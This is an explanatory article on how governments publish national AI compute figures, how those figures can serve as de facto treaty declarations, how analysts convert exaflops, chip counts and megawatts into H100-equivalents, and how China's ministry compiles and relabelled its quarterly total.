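# Published National Compute Figures and Sovereign AI Announcements as De Facto Declarations

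## What counts as a declaration of national computing power

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from AI chips (also called accelerators, or GPUs), which are processors designed to do many simple calculations at once. Companies install thousands of them in data centres, and a country's computing power for AI is roughly the number of calculations that all the AI chips on its territory can do per second.

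Researchers who design international agreements on AI want states to report their national computing power to one another, much as parties to arms treaties report their missiles or tanks. No treaty requires this yet, but several governments voluntarily publish figures for the compute they hold or plan to build, mostly for investors, industry and voters at home. Foreign officials and analysts read these figures as statements of capability. How well such a figure can substitute for a formal declaration depends on what it includes and whether anyone abroad can check it.

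### Why one state wants to know another's compute

A developer trains a model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over data, and in recent years more operations have generally produced more capable models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would halt the training of the most powerful systems, puts growth in compute first among the causes of recent progress. By its figures, sixteen H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit, need about a week for a training run of 10²² operations. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that the draft places near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴, or three hundred times as many. At the same pace, sixteen chips would need almost six years to train it, while some 5,000 chips working together with no loss of efficiency would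 need a week. An owner of few chips could in principle train such a model, but it would take years. The same chips also run finished models for users, so a country's stock of chips limits how widely it can use AI as well as what it can train.

Compute is only a stand-in for capability. According to the draft, better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability about threefold each year, so a fixed stock of chips still supports better models over time. The draft still limits compute, because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it, whereas chips are physical, expensive and countable.

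A de facto declaration is a figure that a government publishes for domestic or commercial reasons and that other states can use as if the government had declared it to them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a newsletter article that tries to count China's chips source by source, says Washington needs a credible number to know whether its export controls work and how far ahead of China it is, and to follow what China does next. Under the article, a reader linked to a speech on a Chinese government website that contains a national total, and asked whether it changed the estimate. The speech was not a report to Washington, but a foreign analyst could still use the total, which makes it a de facto declaration.

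### What the proposals ask states to report

Diplomats have long called deliberate openness of this sort a confidence-building measure, meaning a step, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce the risk of misjudging one another. CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), a think-tank paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, traces the practice to the aftermath of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 and reached an agreement on incidents at sea in 1972, and a conference in Helsinki formalised the concept in 1975. States can take such steps jointly or alone, so the lack of a treaty does not by itself disqualify a figure that one government publishes unprompted.

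Reporting what a state owns is a standard confidence-building measure. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps a repository of measures that have been tried, and its *Military confidence building measures* includes exchanging information on national weapons holdings. Governments have been able to report their military spending to the UN since 1981, and the General Assembly added a register of arms imports and exports in 1991. The repository also recommends common methods for measuring defence spending and a joint commission to resolve disputes over data, but states have agreed on neither for compute.

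Early lists of measures for AI left compute out. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, report on a workshop whose participants settled on:

- crisis hotlines
- sharing of incidents
- published documentation of models
- ways to mark AI-generated content
- joint testing and exercises
- sharing of datasets and evaluations

States might hold back from declaring more because they dislike agreements that expose too much of their capabilities. Rivals may also have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their models can do, and the same plausibly applies to their chips. A government courting investors gains from reporting a large number, while one that fears tighter export controls may prefer to report a small one.

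Requests for hardware data come mainly from researchers who study how to verify an AI agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that seven include a registry of chip locations. The eighth, a scheme for a global "pause button", also includes chip registries, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), which describes international proposals in general as conceptual or in early negotiation.

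The draft treaty against superintelligence would require the most detailed declarations. Each party would have 120 days to submit a register of every chip cluster with more peak speed than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Parties would update it at least every 90 days. A party with doubts could question another party, which would have to acknowledge the question within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days.

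The same draft also describes a milder, gradual path that starts with limited declarations. The United States and China would give each other yearly confidential disclosures covering the hardware behind their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of the data centres. Other countries could voluntarily report how many data centres they have above an agreed size. Another milder proposal, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), is for allied states to share limited, aggregated information about data centres and cloud computing jobs, alongside a chip registry. Of everything these proposals request, aggregated information is closest to the totals that governments already publish.

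A country could count data centres instead of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers requiring countries to disclose every data centre above about 5 megawatts, but finds this clumsy. By a 2024 estimate, more than 80 per cent of data-centre power went to non-AI work, so most listed sites would hold no AI chips, and some would run classified government networks.

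None of these documents treats a declaration as proof. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, use "declared" to mean self-reported, and split verification into checking that declared compute is used as its owner says and checking that nobody is hiding more. The draft treaty predicts that under voluntary schemes, China and the United States would each assume the other is hiding chips. The United Nations' *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2026) is more favorable to voluntary transparency declarations, listing them among the practical measures for emerging technologies, but it adds that openness alone no longer secures accountability.

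The two documents disagree less than they appear to, because they set different standards. A ban on superintelligence fails if one party conceals a single large cluster. But a confidence-building measure does some good if it makes a rival's estimate more accurate, which an incomplete voluntary figure might do.

Governments have started with alerts about AI incidents rather than reports of how many chips they have. In September 2026 the United States and China proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. Sedensky (2026), in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*, reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted more transparency between the two leading AI powers. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, count mistrust among the obstacles.

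### Holdings, targets and announced capacity

Press coverage of national compute conflates quantities that can differ a hundredfold. A fictional example, a data centre at Harrow Point, shows how.

In January of the first year, a minister and a foreign investor sign a memorandum for an AI campus that would draw one gigawatt of electrical power when finished. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 megawatts with roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, the campus would have about a million. The site, Harrow Point, is still a field. The investor has not raised the money, the grid operator has not approved a connection, and nobody has ordered a chip. The gigawatt is announced capacity, which means compute or electrical power that somebody names in a deal or plan, whether or not anyone has financed, licensed or built it.

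In June the government publishes an AI strategy that promises 100,000 GPUs by the end of the fifth year, most of them from the campus. This figure is a target, meaning compute that a government says will exist by a future date.

During the second year the investor finances a first phase of 50 megawatts and orders 40,000 chips. The exporting country licenses half the order. In the third year the supplier delivers those 20,000 chips and technicians install them, but the cooling plant is late, and on 31 December only 12,000 are running. The country's holding at Harrow Point on that date is 12,000 chips, because a holding is the compute installed and working on a stated date.

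One newspaper can report a one-gigawatt campus, another 100,000 GPUs and a third 40,000 chips on order, each with a sound source. The number of chips in operation is a little over 1 per cent of what the gigawatt implied. Readers cannot add the figures together, because the 100,000-GPU target already includes the campus. A country's stock can also shrink as chips burn out with use, and ChinaTalk's count of China's chips does not include this loss.

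A country's current chip holdings help a foreign defence ministry estimate what that country could train this month, while its targets and announcements are evidence of ambition and of money it may spend later. A government that mistakes a rival's planned chips for existing ones overestimates the rival and may speed up its own programme in response.

### Five questions to put to a figure

Coverage is the share of a country's compute that a published figure includes. A government may count only the machines it owns, or the chips that private companies offer through a public scheme, or everything in the country. Coverage is harder to judge when companies use servers abroad. ChinaTalk's estimate includes servers that Chinese companies use remotely in Southeast Asia and elsewhere, which a strictly territorial total would leave out.

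Governments state computing power in chips, megawatts or exaflops. An exaflops is a billion billion arithmetic operations per second. Figures in exaflops are comparable only at the same precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number in a calculation. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* compares a Chinese ministry's total with a supercomputer ranking that uses much higher precision, and acknowledges only later that the two are not directly comparable. Specialists also make mistakes with units. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a world total of 20.2 million chips from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. ChinaTalk cites what looks like the same total as 20 million H100-equivalents. Both can be right only if the average chip is about as fast as Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's newer B200 is about two and a half times as fast.

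The compute in a declaration may be planned, ordered, installed or in use. Installed chips may still be unused, as the 8,000 idle chips at Harrow Point show.

*How regularly does the government publish?* According to the United Nations report, regular reporting keeps transparency measures meaningful, and the 90-day updates in the draft treaty follow the same logic. A single figure is soon out of date when companies are buying chips by the hundred thousand. A series of figures based on a fixed definition also lets outsiders measure growth and notice when one year's figure is inconsistent with the next.

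An analyst abroad can test a claim about one huge campus fairly well, but a national total spread over hundreds of buildings is much harder to check. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, chiefly by their cooling equipment, but might miss smaller ones. Epoch AI, which looked only for large sites, has located facilities with 15 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips, although it could trace more than three quarters of the chips to the company that owns them. To check a national total, the analyst therefore has to work from sales records and company accounts.

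Published compute figures use several different units. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology reports a national total in exaflops for "intelligent computing power", its statistical category for AI compute. India counts GPUs under the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme. The United Kingdom has set a 2030 target in "AI exaflops" for its AI Research Resource, which provides public compute for research. The European Union plans "AI factories" and larger "gigafactories", and describes the gigafactories by their number of chips. The Gulf states announce campuses in gigawatts. The United States, which by most estimates has more compute than any of them, publishes no single figure. The Star attributes this to private companies owning most of the infrastructure and measuring it by different standards.

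## Converting exaflops, chip counts and megawatts into one unit

Analysts usually compare a total in exaflops, a GPU count and a campus's power in gigawatts by converting all three into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Most mistakes come from using the wrong peak speed in the conversion, because Nvidia publishes several for every chip.

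### One chip, several speeds

Weather simulations often use 64-bit precision (FP64), because small rounding errors would otherwise build up over billions of steps. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, so AI developers mostly use 16 bits (FP16) or 8 (FP8). On the H100, FP8 needs half the storage of FP16 and doubles the operations per second (NVIDIA, 2022). Moving from FP32 to FP16 raises the chip's speed much more, about fifteenfold, because at FP16 it can use its Tensor Cores, circuits that only multiply grids of numbers. AI work consists largely of such multiplications.

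Sparsity doubles the rating again. If a developer has set half of a model's numbers to zero in a regular pattern, the chip can skip them. The sparse rating includes the skipped operations, unlike the dense rating. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the documentation for its database of AI data centres, most training runs for leading models use 8-bit numbers without sparsity, so the dense rating is closer to how developers use the chips.

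The table below uses the speeds NVIDIA lists for the H100, with the sparse ratings halved to get the dense ones. A teraflops is a trillion operations per second. The third column applies each speed to a hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100s, and the last column works backwards from a government's claim to own "10 exaflops".

| Rating | One H100 (teraflops) | 10,000 H100s (exaflops) | H100s behind a claim of 10 exaflops |
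|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 34 | 0.34 | 294,000 |
| FP32 | 67 | 0.67 | 149,000 |
| FP16 dense | 989 | 9.9 | 10,100 |
| FP16 sparse | 1,979 | 19.8 | 5,050 |
| FP8 dense | 1,979 | 19.8 | 5,050 |
| FP8 sparse | 3,958 | 39.6 | 2,530 |

The same 10,000 chips can be rated at a third of an exaflops or almost forty, depending on the numerical precision used. A ministry that switched from FP32 to FP16 would multiply its reported total by fifteen without buying any chips, so China's change of precision matters when comparing its figures across years. The UK's "AI exaflops" also count lower-precision operations, so they are far higher than FP64 exaflops for the same machines.

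Supercomputer specialists can make the same mismatched comparison as The Star, because in their field an exaflops normally means FP64. Eadline (2023), in *ExaFLOPS; You Keep Using That Word*, tried to reconcile a reported total for China with the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and found the Chinese total nearly forty times as large as all 500 machines combined. An industry analyst suggested that, besides the difference in precision, the total probably included the data centres of cloud companies, many of which submit nothing to the ranking. Eadline adds that the Top500 records the speed a machine achieves on a test that runs all of it at once, whereas an aggregate adds up the speeds on the chips' data sheets and is often quite a bit higher.

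### From exaflops to H100-equivalents

Two formulas cover most published figures:

exaflops = number of chips × peak teraflops per chip ÷ 1,000,000

H100e = stated exaflops × 1,000,000 ÷ the H100's teraflops at the same precision and rating

Epoch AI uses dense 8-bit operations, so its divisor is 1,979 teraflops. The invented cluster has 19.8 exaflops on that basis, and the division gives the correct count of 10,000 chips. The count is wrong when the published figure and the divisor use different conventions. If the owner advertises the sparse figure of 39.6 exaflops and an analyst divides by the dense speed, the cluster appears to have 20,000 chips. If the owner publishes 9.9 exaflops at FP16 and the analyst divides by the 8-bit speed, it appears to have 5,000.

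The other common convention uses 16-bit operations. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will perform 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second. Dividing by the H100's dense FP16 speed gives about 20 million H100e. Mistakenly using its 8-bit speed would halve the result to about 10 million.

When analysts apply each convention consistently, the two usually agree. They give the same result for any chip that, like the H100, is exactly twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. Nvidia's older A100 has no FP8 mode, so analysts use its speed on 8-bit whole numbers, which is 624 trillion operations per second, against 312 trillion at FP16. Under either convention, the A100 counts as 0.32 H100e and the B200 as about 2.5, so the choice doesn't change the total for a national stock made up of these chips.

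The choice of precision does matter for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation. Nvidia rates one Rubin GPU at 17,500 teraflops for dense FP8 but only 4,000 for dense FP16, so it counts as 8.8 H100e at FP8 and 4.0 at FP16. A cluster of 10,000 Rubins would be 88,000 H100e or 40,000. The FP8 figure suits a developer who trains in 8 bits, while one who still needs 16 should be measured by the FP16 figure. As countries install Rubins, a government that publishes at FP16 and a foreign analyst who counts at FP8 will get increasingly different totals for the same machines.

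FP64 performance no longer works as a common unit. According to NVIDIA's specifications, a rack of 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, the successors to the B200, delivers 100 teraflops at FP64. That is 1.4 teraflops per chip, compared with 34 for an H100. A government that replaced its H100s one for one with these chips and counted at FP64 would report a 96 per cent fall in computing power, although each new chip is about two and a half times as fast at FP8.

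Data sheets are easy to misread even when the analyst knows which precision to use. Nvidia gives the H100's FP8 speed with sparsity and Rubin's without it, so the printed numbers make Rubin look 4.4 times as fast as the H100 when it is 8.8 times as fast. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* lists a B200 at about 10,000 teraflops of dense FP8. Nvidia's figure is 20,000 for two chips with sparsity, so one chip's dense speed is 5,000. Using the article's figure would double the estimated compute of any B200 fleet.

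Chip counts can also be ambiguous. Nvidia sells B200s in pairs, as a "superchip" called the GB200, and puts 36 of these pairs in a rack called the GB200 NVL72. A company that announces "50,000 GB200s" could mean 50,000 GPUs or 100,000. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources who use such phrases usually mean single GPUs.

### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

A figure in megawatts could refer to several points along the path that electricity takes to the chips. Epoch AI breaks the path down for a data centre full of GB200 systems running at its peak:

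- The servers draw 1.53 times as much as the GPUs alone, because they also contain ordinary processors and other parts.
- All the computing equipment together, including the switches that connect the servers, draws 1.14 times as much as the servers. This is the IT power.
- The whole site draws about 1.4 times the IT power, because of cooling, lighting and electrical losses. This is the site power.

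Multiplied together, these come to 2.44, so the GPUs account for only about 41 per cent of the site's power. The last ratio varies with the owner. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. The conversion is then:

IT power = site power ÷ 1.2 (or 1.4)

H100e = IT power ÷ IT power per H100e

The second divisor depends on which chips the owner installs. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, an entry on a data centre in Memphis, lists the site at 100,000 H100e and 139 MW of IT power in September 2024, when it held H100s, which works out to 1.39 kW per H100. At that rate, the hypothetical cluster of 10,000 H100s needs 13.9 MW of IT power, and the whole site needs about 19.5 MW, though the GPUs themselves draw at most 7 MW.

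Newer chips do far more work per kilowatt. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that a campus under construction in Abu Dhabi will hold about 2.02 million H100e on 1,000 MW of IT power in early 2028, or roughly half a kilowatt each. It estimates 253,000 H100e for the first 200 MW, which it expected to open in December 2026, or 0.79 kilowatts each. With H100s, 1,000 MW would power only about 720,000 chips.

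If the announced gigawatt is site power, the count falls again, to about 1.4 million H100e with the newer chips and a little over 500,000 with H100s. "One gigawatt" can therefore mean anything from half a million to two million H100e. The rule of thumb of one kilowatt per H100e, which gave the fictional Harrow Point a million, falls in the middle of that range. It is reasonable when an announcement gives no further details, but knowing which chips will be used gives a much better estimate.

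Google's data centre in Omaha shows the effect of chip generation at constant power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists five buildings with 79 MW of IT power each. The first opened in April 2024 and added 40,000 H100e. The second added 48,000 seven months later, and the third added 111,000 in mid-2026. Epoch AI expects 304,000 from the fourth and 401,000 from the fifth, both due in 2028, so the last building would hold ten times as much compute as the first. These compute estimates depend on which chips each building holds, which Epoch AI mostly infers from the building's owner and opening date.

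Power use per H100e can differ as much between countries. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 81,000 H100e on 170 MW of IT power at a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia in August 2026. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, against about 0.7 in the Google building that opened two months earlier. Ranking countries by megawatts would place those with less efficient chips too high.

The choice of precision also affects conversions from megawatts. NVIDIA fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100 MW data centre, which is about 354,000 H100e at FP8 or 162,000 at FP16.

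A site's capacity is the most electricity it can draw at once, and its average consumption is lower. Epoch AI finds that consumption is typically 60 to 80 per cent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. An analyst who estimates chip counts from a country's electricity statistics will undercount the chips unless they first scale consumption up to capacity.

### What peak speed leaves out

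Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the US tightened its export limits on arithmetic speed in 2023. Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans* lists the chip at 296 teraflops at FP8, or 0.15 H100e. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which add only 224,000 H100e to the country's total. Yet SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported before mass production began that the H20 was over 20 per cent faster than the H100 at running language models.

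The explanation is memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip's memory can supply data. A language model produces text a piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to fetch billions of stored values and do only a little arithmetic on each. The arithmetic circuits are therefore idle most of the time, and memory bandwidth limits the speed. The H20's memory delivers 4.0 terabytes per second and the H100's delivers 3.35. Measured by memory bandwidth, China's H20s would equal about 1.8 million H100s, eight times their value in H100e. Training depends more on arithmetic, so the H100e figure is more accurate for that use.

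This is the unit's most serious weakness for a reader of national totals, because a country's chips may spend much of their time running models for users. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, which urged Washington to block H20 shipments, argues that running models has also become central to training them and improving their capabilities. If so, a total in H100e would understate what a country with many H20s can do, even at the frontier. The unit also understates the H200, though by less. The H200 counts as exactly one H100e because its FP8 speed is the same as the H100's, but it has 43 per cent more memory bandwidth, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*.

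The US Commerce Department's export control bureau now uses both measures. Its rule (BIS, 2026) allows case-by-case review of certain chip sales to China only if the chip falls below limits on both processing performance and memory bandwidth. A government could just as easily report total bandwidth alongside its exaflops, since chip data sheets give both bandwidth and processing performance.

Training a large model also requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, and data moves between chips much more slowly than within them. Eight B200s can together read 64 terabytes per second from their own memory but pass only 14.4 between them, according to ChinaTalk. The article imagines two countries with 2 million H100e each. One has 1.55 million chips, including 300,000 of the best, in a handful of data centres. The other has 7 million, mostly old or weak, and its 50,000 best chips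 are scattered across several sites. ChinaTalk concludes that only the first could train the next generation of models, however many more weak chips the second added. Some of the second country's disadvantage comes from the scattering, which the article assumed and a government could fix by moving its chips. Even so, a total in H100e doesn't show how many chips a country needed to reach it or how many of them work together.

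Poor software can also keep a chip well below its rated speed. Developers for Nvidia chips rely on CUDA, the company's mature set of programming tools. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the Chinese alternatives as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds, and says the question will stay open until someone tests Huawei's hardware independently.

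Even good chips with good software run well below their peak speed. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that goes into useful arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Estimation* assumes 30 per cent in a worked example for a model trained in 2020. At that rate, the invented cluster of 10,000 H100s, using dense FP8 throughout, would take about six days to perform the 3 × 10²⁴ operations behind DeepSeek-V3. It would take less than two days at peak speed and about twelve at 15 per cent utilisation. Outsiders can look up a chip's peak speed, but they seldom know its owner's utilisation.

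## How China compiles its national computing-power figure

Every quarter the Chinese government publishes a figure for the country's total AI compute. For the end of September 2026 it was 2,592 exaflops. Converting that figure into a number of chips requires knowing the numerical precision used. Officials seem to have changed the precision in early 2025 without announcing it, which multiplied the figure by about eight. Anyone who missed the change would conclude that China had installed most of its AI compute within three months.

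### Who publishes the figure

The main publisher of the figure is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates telecoms. About three weeks after each quarter ends, a ministry official announces the latest total at a government press conference. Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026) reports the January announcement of 1,590 exaflops for 2025, and Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China's Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026) reports the April announcement, for the end of March. In July, Xinhua (2026) reported 2,185 exaflops for the end of June. The October figure was 2,592 exaflops for the end of September, which 周 and 赵 (2026) reported in a single sentence of *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS*, along with year-on-year growth of 146 per cent. The ministry repeated the figure in November, according to Yicai's *工信部：截至9月底，我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS，同比增长146%*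 (2026). These announcements are about as frequent as the 90-day updates that the draft treaty on superintelligence would require.

The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), publishes white papers on computing power that contain the fullest public account of how anyone in the Chinese government counts compute.

A separate agency, the National Data Administration, gives totals at conferences and in a yearly report on "Digital China". It counts in petaflops, which are thousandths of an exaflops. CGTN (2026) reported a total of 1.88 million petaflops for March 2026 from one of these conferences, so this is the same figure as the ministry's 1,882 exaflops.

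### Servers sold and servers installed

CAICT estimates AI compute from sales. In its *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index (2022)* (2022), it takes the number of AI servers shipped in China each year, multiplies it by the average computing power of an AI server in that year, and adds up the last six years:

AI compute = sum over six years of (AI servers shipped in the year × average compute per AI server in the year)

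Suppose manufacturers ship 100,000 servers in the first year, at 100 teraflops each, and 200,000 in the second, at 200 teraflops each. After two years the total is 10 + 40 = 50 exaflops. In the seventh year the first 10 exaflops drop out of the total, whether or not those servers are still running.

CAICT gets the shipment numbers from IDC and Gartner, two market research firms. It does the same calculation for ordinary servers, and takes supercomputer figures mainly from public rankings. It states ordinary servers' compute at FP32, so it converts the figures for AI servers and supercomputers to FP32 before adding all three. For 2021 it arrived at 95 exaflops of ordinary compute, 104 of AI compute and 3 of supercomputing, or 202 in total. The 104 exaflops came from just over 500,000 AI servers, or about 200 teraflops each.

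This calculation is unusually open for a government estimate, because an outsider who buys the same market data could repeat most of it. Its weakness is that it counts sales, so it fully counts servers sitting in warehouses and probably misses those built from smuggled chips. Manufacturers shipped 230,000 of the 500,000 AI servers in 2021 itself, so even a few months' delay in installing them would have left the working stock well below 104 exaflops. The first edition, CAICT's *White Paper on China's Computing Power Development Index* (2021), which put the 2020 total at 135 exaflops, also leaves out Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, and counts only servers, not personal computers or phones.

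The method can produce surprising rankings, such as CAICT's count for 2021, which gave China 45 per cent of the world's AI compute and the United States 28 per cent. The National Data Administration's report for 2025 ranks China second, according to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

The 2022 white paper also gives a second total for 2021, which CAICT attributes to the ministry. This total counts facilities instead of sales, and puts the country's data centres and "intelligent computing centres" (data centres for AI) at 140 exaflops. The white paper reports 19 million servers in use in data centres, almost as many as the 20.1 million shipped over six years, yet the facilities have 31 per cent less compute. If 300,000 of the missing servers were AI servers, they would account for the whole gap. Alternatively, the ministry may assume lower speeds.

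The ministry's later figures appear to continue the count of facilities. It put AI compute at 90 exaflops at the end of 2024, which is less than CAICT had counted in 2021. CAICT's detailed formula therefore produces a number that the ministry does not use. The white paper's formula for facilities adds the compute of all data centres to that of all intelligent computing centres. The white paper does not specify the numerical precision or describe how the ministry collects the data.

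### The series and its change of unit

The table lists the main figures in order. From March 2025 onwards they cover AI compute only.

| Date | Exaflops | Precision | Publisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, servers sold | 202, of which 104 AI | FP32 | CAICT |
| 2021, facilities | 140 | not stated | MIIT |
| Target for 2025, set in 2023 | over 300, of which 35% AI | not stated, probably FP32 | MIIT and five other bodies |
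| End of 2024 | 280, of which 90 AI | not stated, probably FP32 | MIIT |
| March 2025 | 748 | not stated, probably FP16 | MIIT |
| June 2025 | 788 | FP16, implied by a later growth rate | MIIT |
| September 2025 | about 1,054, calculated from a later growth rate | FP16, implied | MIIT |
| End of 2025 | 1,590 | FP16, implied | MIIT and National Data Administration |
| March 2026 | 1,882 | FP16 | MIIT and National Data Administration |
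| June 2026 | 2,185 | FP16 | MIIT |
| September 2026 | 2,592 | FP16, implied | MIIT |
| Target for 2030, set in 2026 | 9,800 | not stated, probably FP16 | MIIT |

The early figures are consistent. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) set targets for total compute of 220, 260 and 300 exaflops for 2023, 2024 and 2025, with AI making up 25, 30 and 35 per cent. That implied 78 exaflops of AI compute in 2024 and 105 in 2025. The end-of-2024 figures in China Daily's *China charging ahead in computing power* (2025) were slightly ahead of the plan.

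The plan does not state a precision, but it equates one exaflops with 500,000 mainstream server processors, or 2 teraflops each. CAICT's totals for 2021 imply about 4.8 teraflops at FP32 for an ordinary server, or 2.4 per processor if the server has two, as most do. The two per-processor figures are close, so the ministry was probably also counting at FP32.

The published figure rose from 90 exaflops to 748 in three months. People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025) attributes the higher figure to the ministry and mentions no change of method. Construction cannot explain an eightfold rise in one quarter, especially as the total grew by only 5 per cent in the next. The ministry might have started to count more facilities, but that would explain the whole rise only if it had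 previously missed seven-eighths of the country's AI compute.

A switch from FP32 to FP16 explains the jump much better. An H100's rated speed is about fifteen times as high in FP16 as in FP32. The ratio differs between chips, so an average of eight is plausible for a mixed stock that includes older and Chinese models. Industry analysts were already using figures of this size. According to the journalist 谷, IDC and the server maker Inspur put China's AI compute at 725 exaflops for 2024, eight times the ministry's figure for that year.

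The later announcements support this reading. Xinhua labels the 2,185 exaflops for June 2026 as FP16 and gives growth of 177 per cent over the year. That implies 788 exaflops for June 2025, the same figure a vice-minister announced at the time, according to Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025). The ministry evidently treats the 788 as FP16, and the 748 is too close to it to be in another unit. The change of unit is still an inference, and coverage may also have widened, but most of the jump must come from the unit.

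The switch confused even the Chinese trade press. People's Posts and Telecommunications News describes the 748 exaflops as 35 per cent of the country's total computing power. That would put the total above 2,100 exaflops, up from 280 three months earlier. The newspaper probably printed a share calculated in the old unit next to an amount in the new one.

China's reported AI compute is roughly twice its target for 2025, but foreign readers could make a similar mistake and think it is fifteen times the target. The plan implied 105 exaflops, and the ministry reported 1,590 in a new unit. Dividing the ministry's figure by eight converts it to the old unit and gives about 200 exaflops.

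One ambiguity remains even with the label, because none of the announcements specifies whether the FP16 speeds are dense or sparse.

### The second half of 2025

The total doubled from 788 to 1,590 exaflops between June and December 2025, this time apparently without a change in precision. Xinhua's report of the January press conference mentions no change in coverage either, and notes only that Chinese companies had released several new AI chips during the year.

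The growth rate for September 2026 helps to date the rise. If 2,592 exaflops was 146 per cent more than a year earlier, the total for September 2025 was about 1,054. The ministry's count therefore grew by these amounts:

- 40 exaflops in the second quarter of 2025
- 266 in the third
- 536 in the fourth
- 292 in the first quarter of 2026
- 303 in the second
- 407 in the third

The unusually large increase in the fourth quarter of 2025 may have come from companies finishing more data centres than usual before the end of the year. The ministry may also have begun to count facilities that it had previously missed. In August 2025, according to Huanqiu, it had just connected ten provinces to a national platform that collects data about computing facilities. Better reporting from the provinces would raise the total even if no new chips were installed.

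An earlier figure shows that coverage can change without explanation. China's "East Data, West Computing" programme steers data centres towards eight regional hubs. The National Data Administration put the hubs' computing power at 215.5 exaflops in the first quarter of 2025, with 80.8 per cent of it (174 exaflops) for AI, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News. By August the agency was reporting 620 exaflops of AI compute, according to Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally* (2025). The hubs' AI compute had apparently more than tripled while the national total grew by about 4 per cent. The agency must have counted something different, perhaps whole provinces instead of the designated clusters within them. A change of precision doesn't explain the jump, because 174 exaflops at FP32 would have been nearly twice the national total.

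If wider coverage caused part of the doubling, the growth rates of 177 and 146 per cent are too high, because both compare a wider count with a narrower one. Growth since December 2025 avoids this problem. The total rose by 63 per cent in nine months, or about 92 per cent a year. This is still very fast, but a foreign ministry that extrapolated from 146 per cent would overestimate China's compute by more each year it looked ahead. The Chinese ministry's figure for the end of 2026, due in January, will be the first to allow a yearly growth rate measured from a total after the jump.

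### Two agencies and a monitoring platform

For about a year, the ministry and the National Data Administration gave nearly the same figures. The agency's 780,000 petaflops (780 exaflops) in August 2025 was close to the ministry's 788 exaflops for June, and their figures matched for the end of 2025 and for March 2026.

They then diverged. According to Internet Info Agency (2026), Hu Jianbo, the director of the National Institute of Data Development, told an industry fair in August 2026 that China had 2.4 million petaflops (2,400 exaflops) at the end of June. That was 10 per cent more than the 2,185 exaflops the ministry had announced for the same date. He also said capacity had grown 50.9 per cent since the end of 2025, whereas the ministry's figures imply 37 per cent. An anonymous web post, 0dev's *China's Intelligent Computing Capacity Reaches 2.45 Million PFLOPS*, attributes a July figure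 of 2.45 million petaflops to the National Data Administration, which would be consistent with Hu's. The post is weak evidence by itself, but Hu's statement shows that a difference in dates cannot fully explain the gap.

The gap in June was 215 exaflops, equivalent to 217,000 H100s at dense FP16 and enough for several of the world's larger training clusters. An outside analyst should therefore allow for an error of at least 10 per cent in either total, in addition to any doubt about whether the chips exist.

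Officials are trying to replace estimates with automatic measurement. In July 2026 Xie Cun, who heads the ministry's information and communications bureau, said the ministry was building a national monitoring system on its China Computing Power Platform, which had connected the ten provinces. The ministry's plan for the sector up to 2030, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026), calls for connecting the platform nationwide and extending automatic monitoring, including of energy efficiency and renewable electricity use. The aim is commercial, as the plan links monitoring to matching customers with suppliers so that less capacity sits idle.

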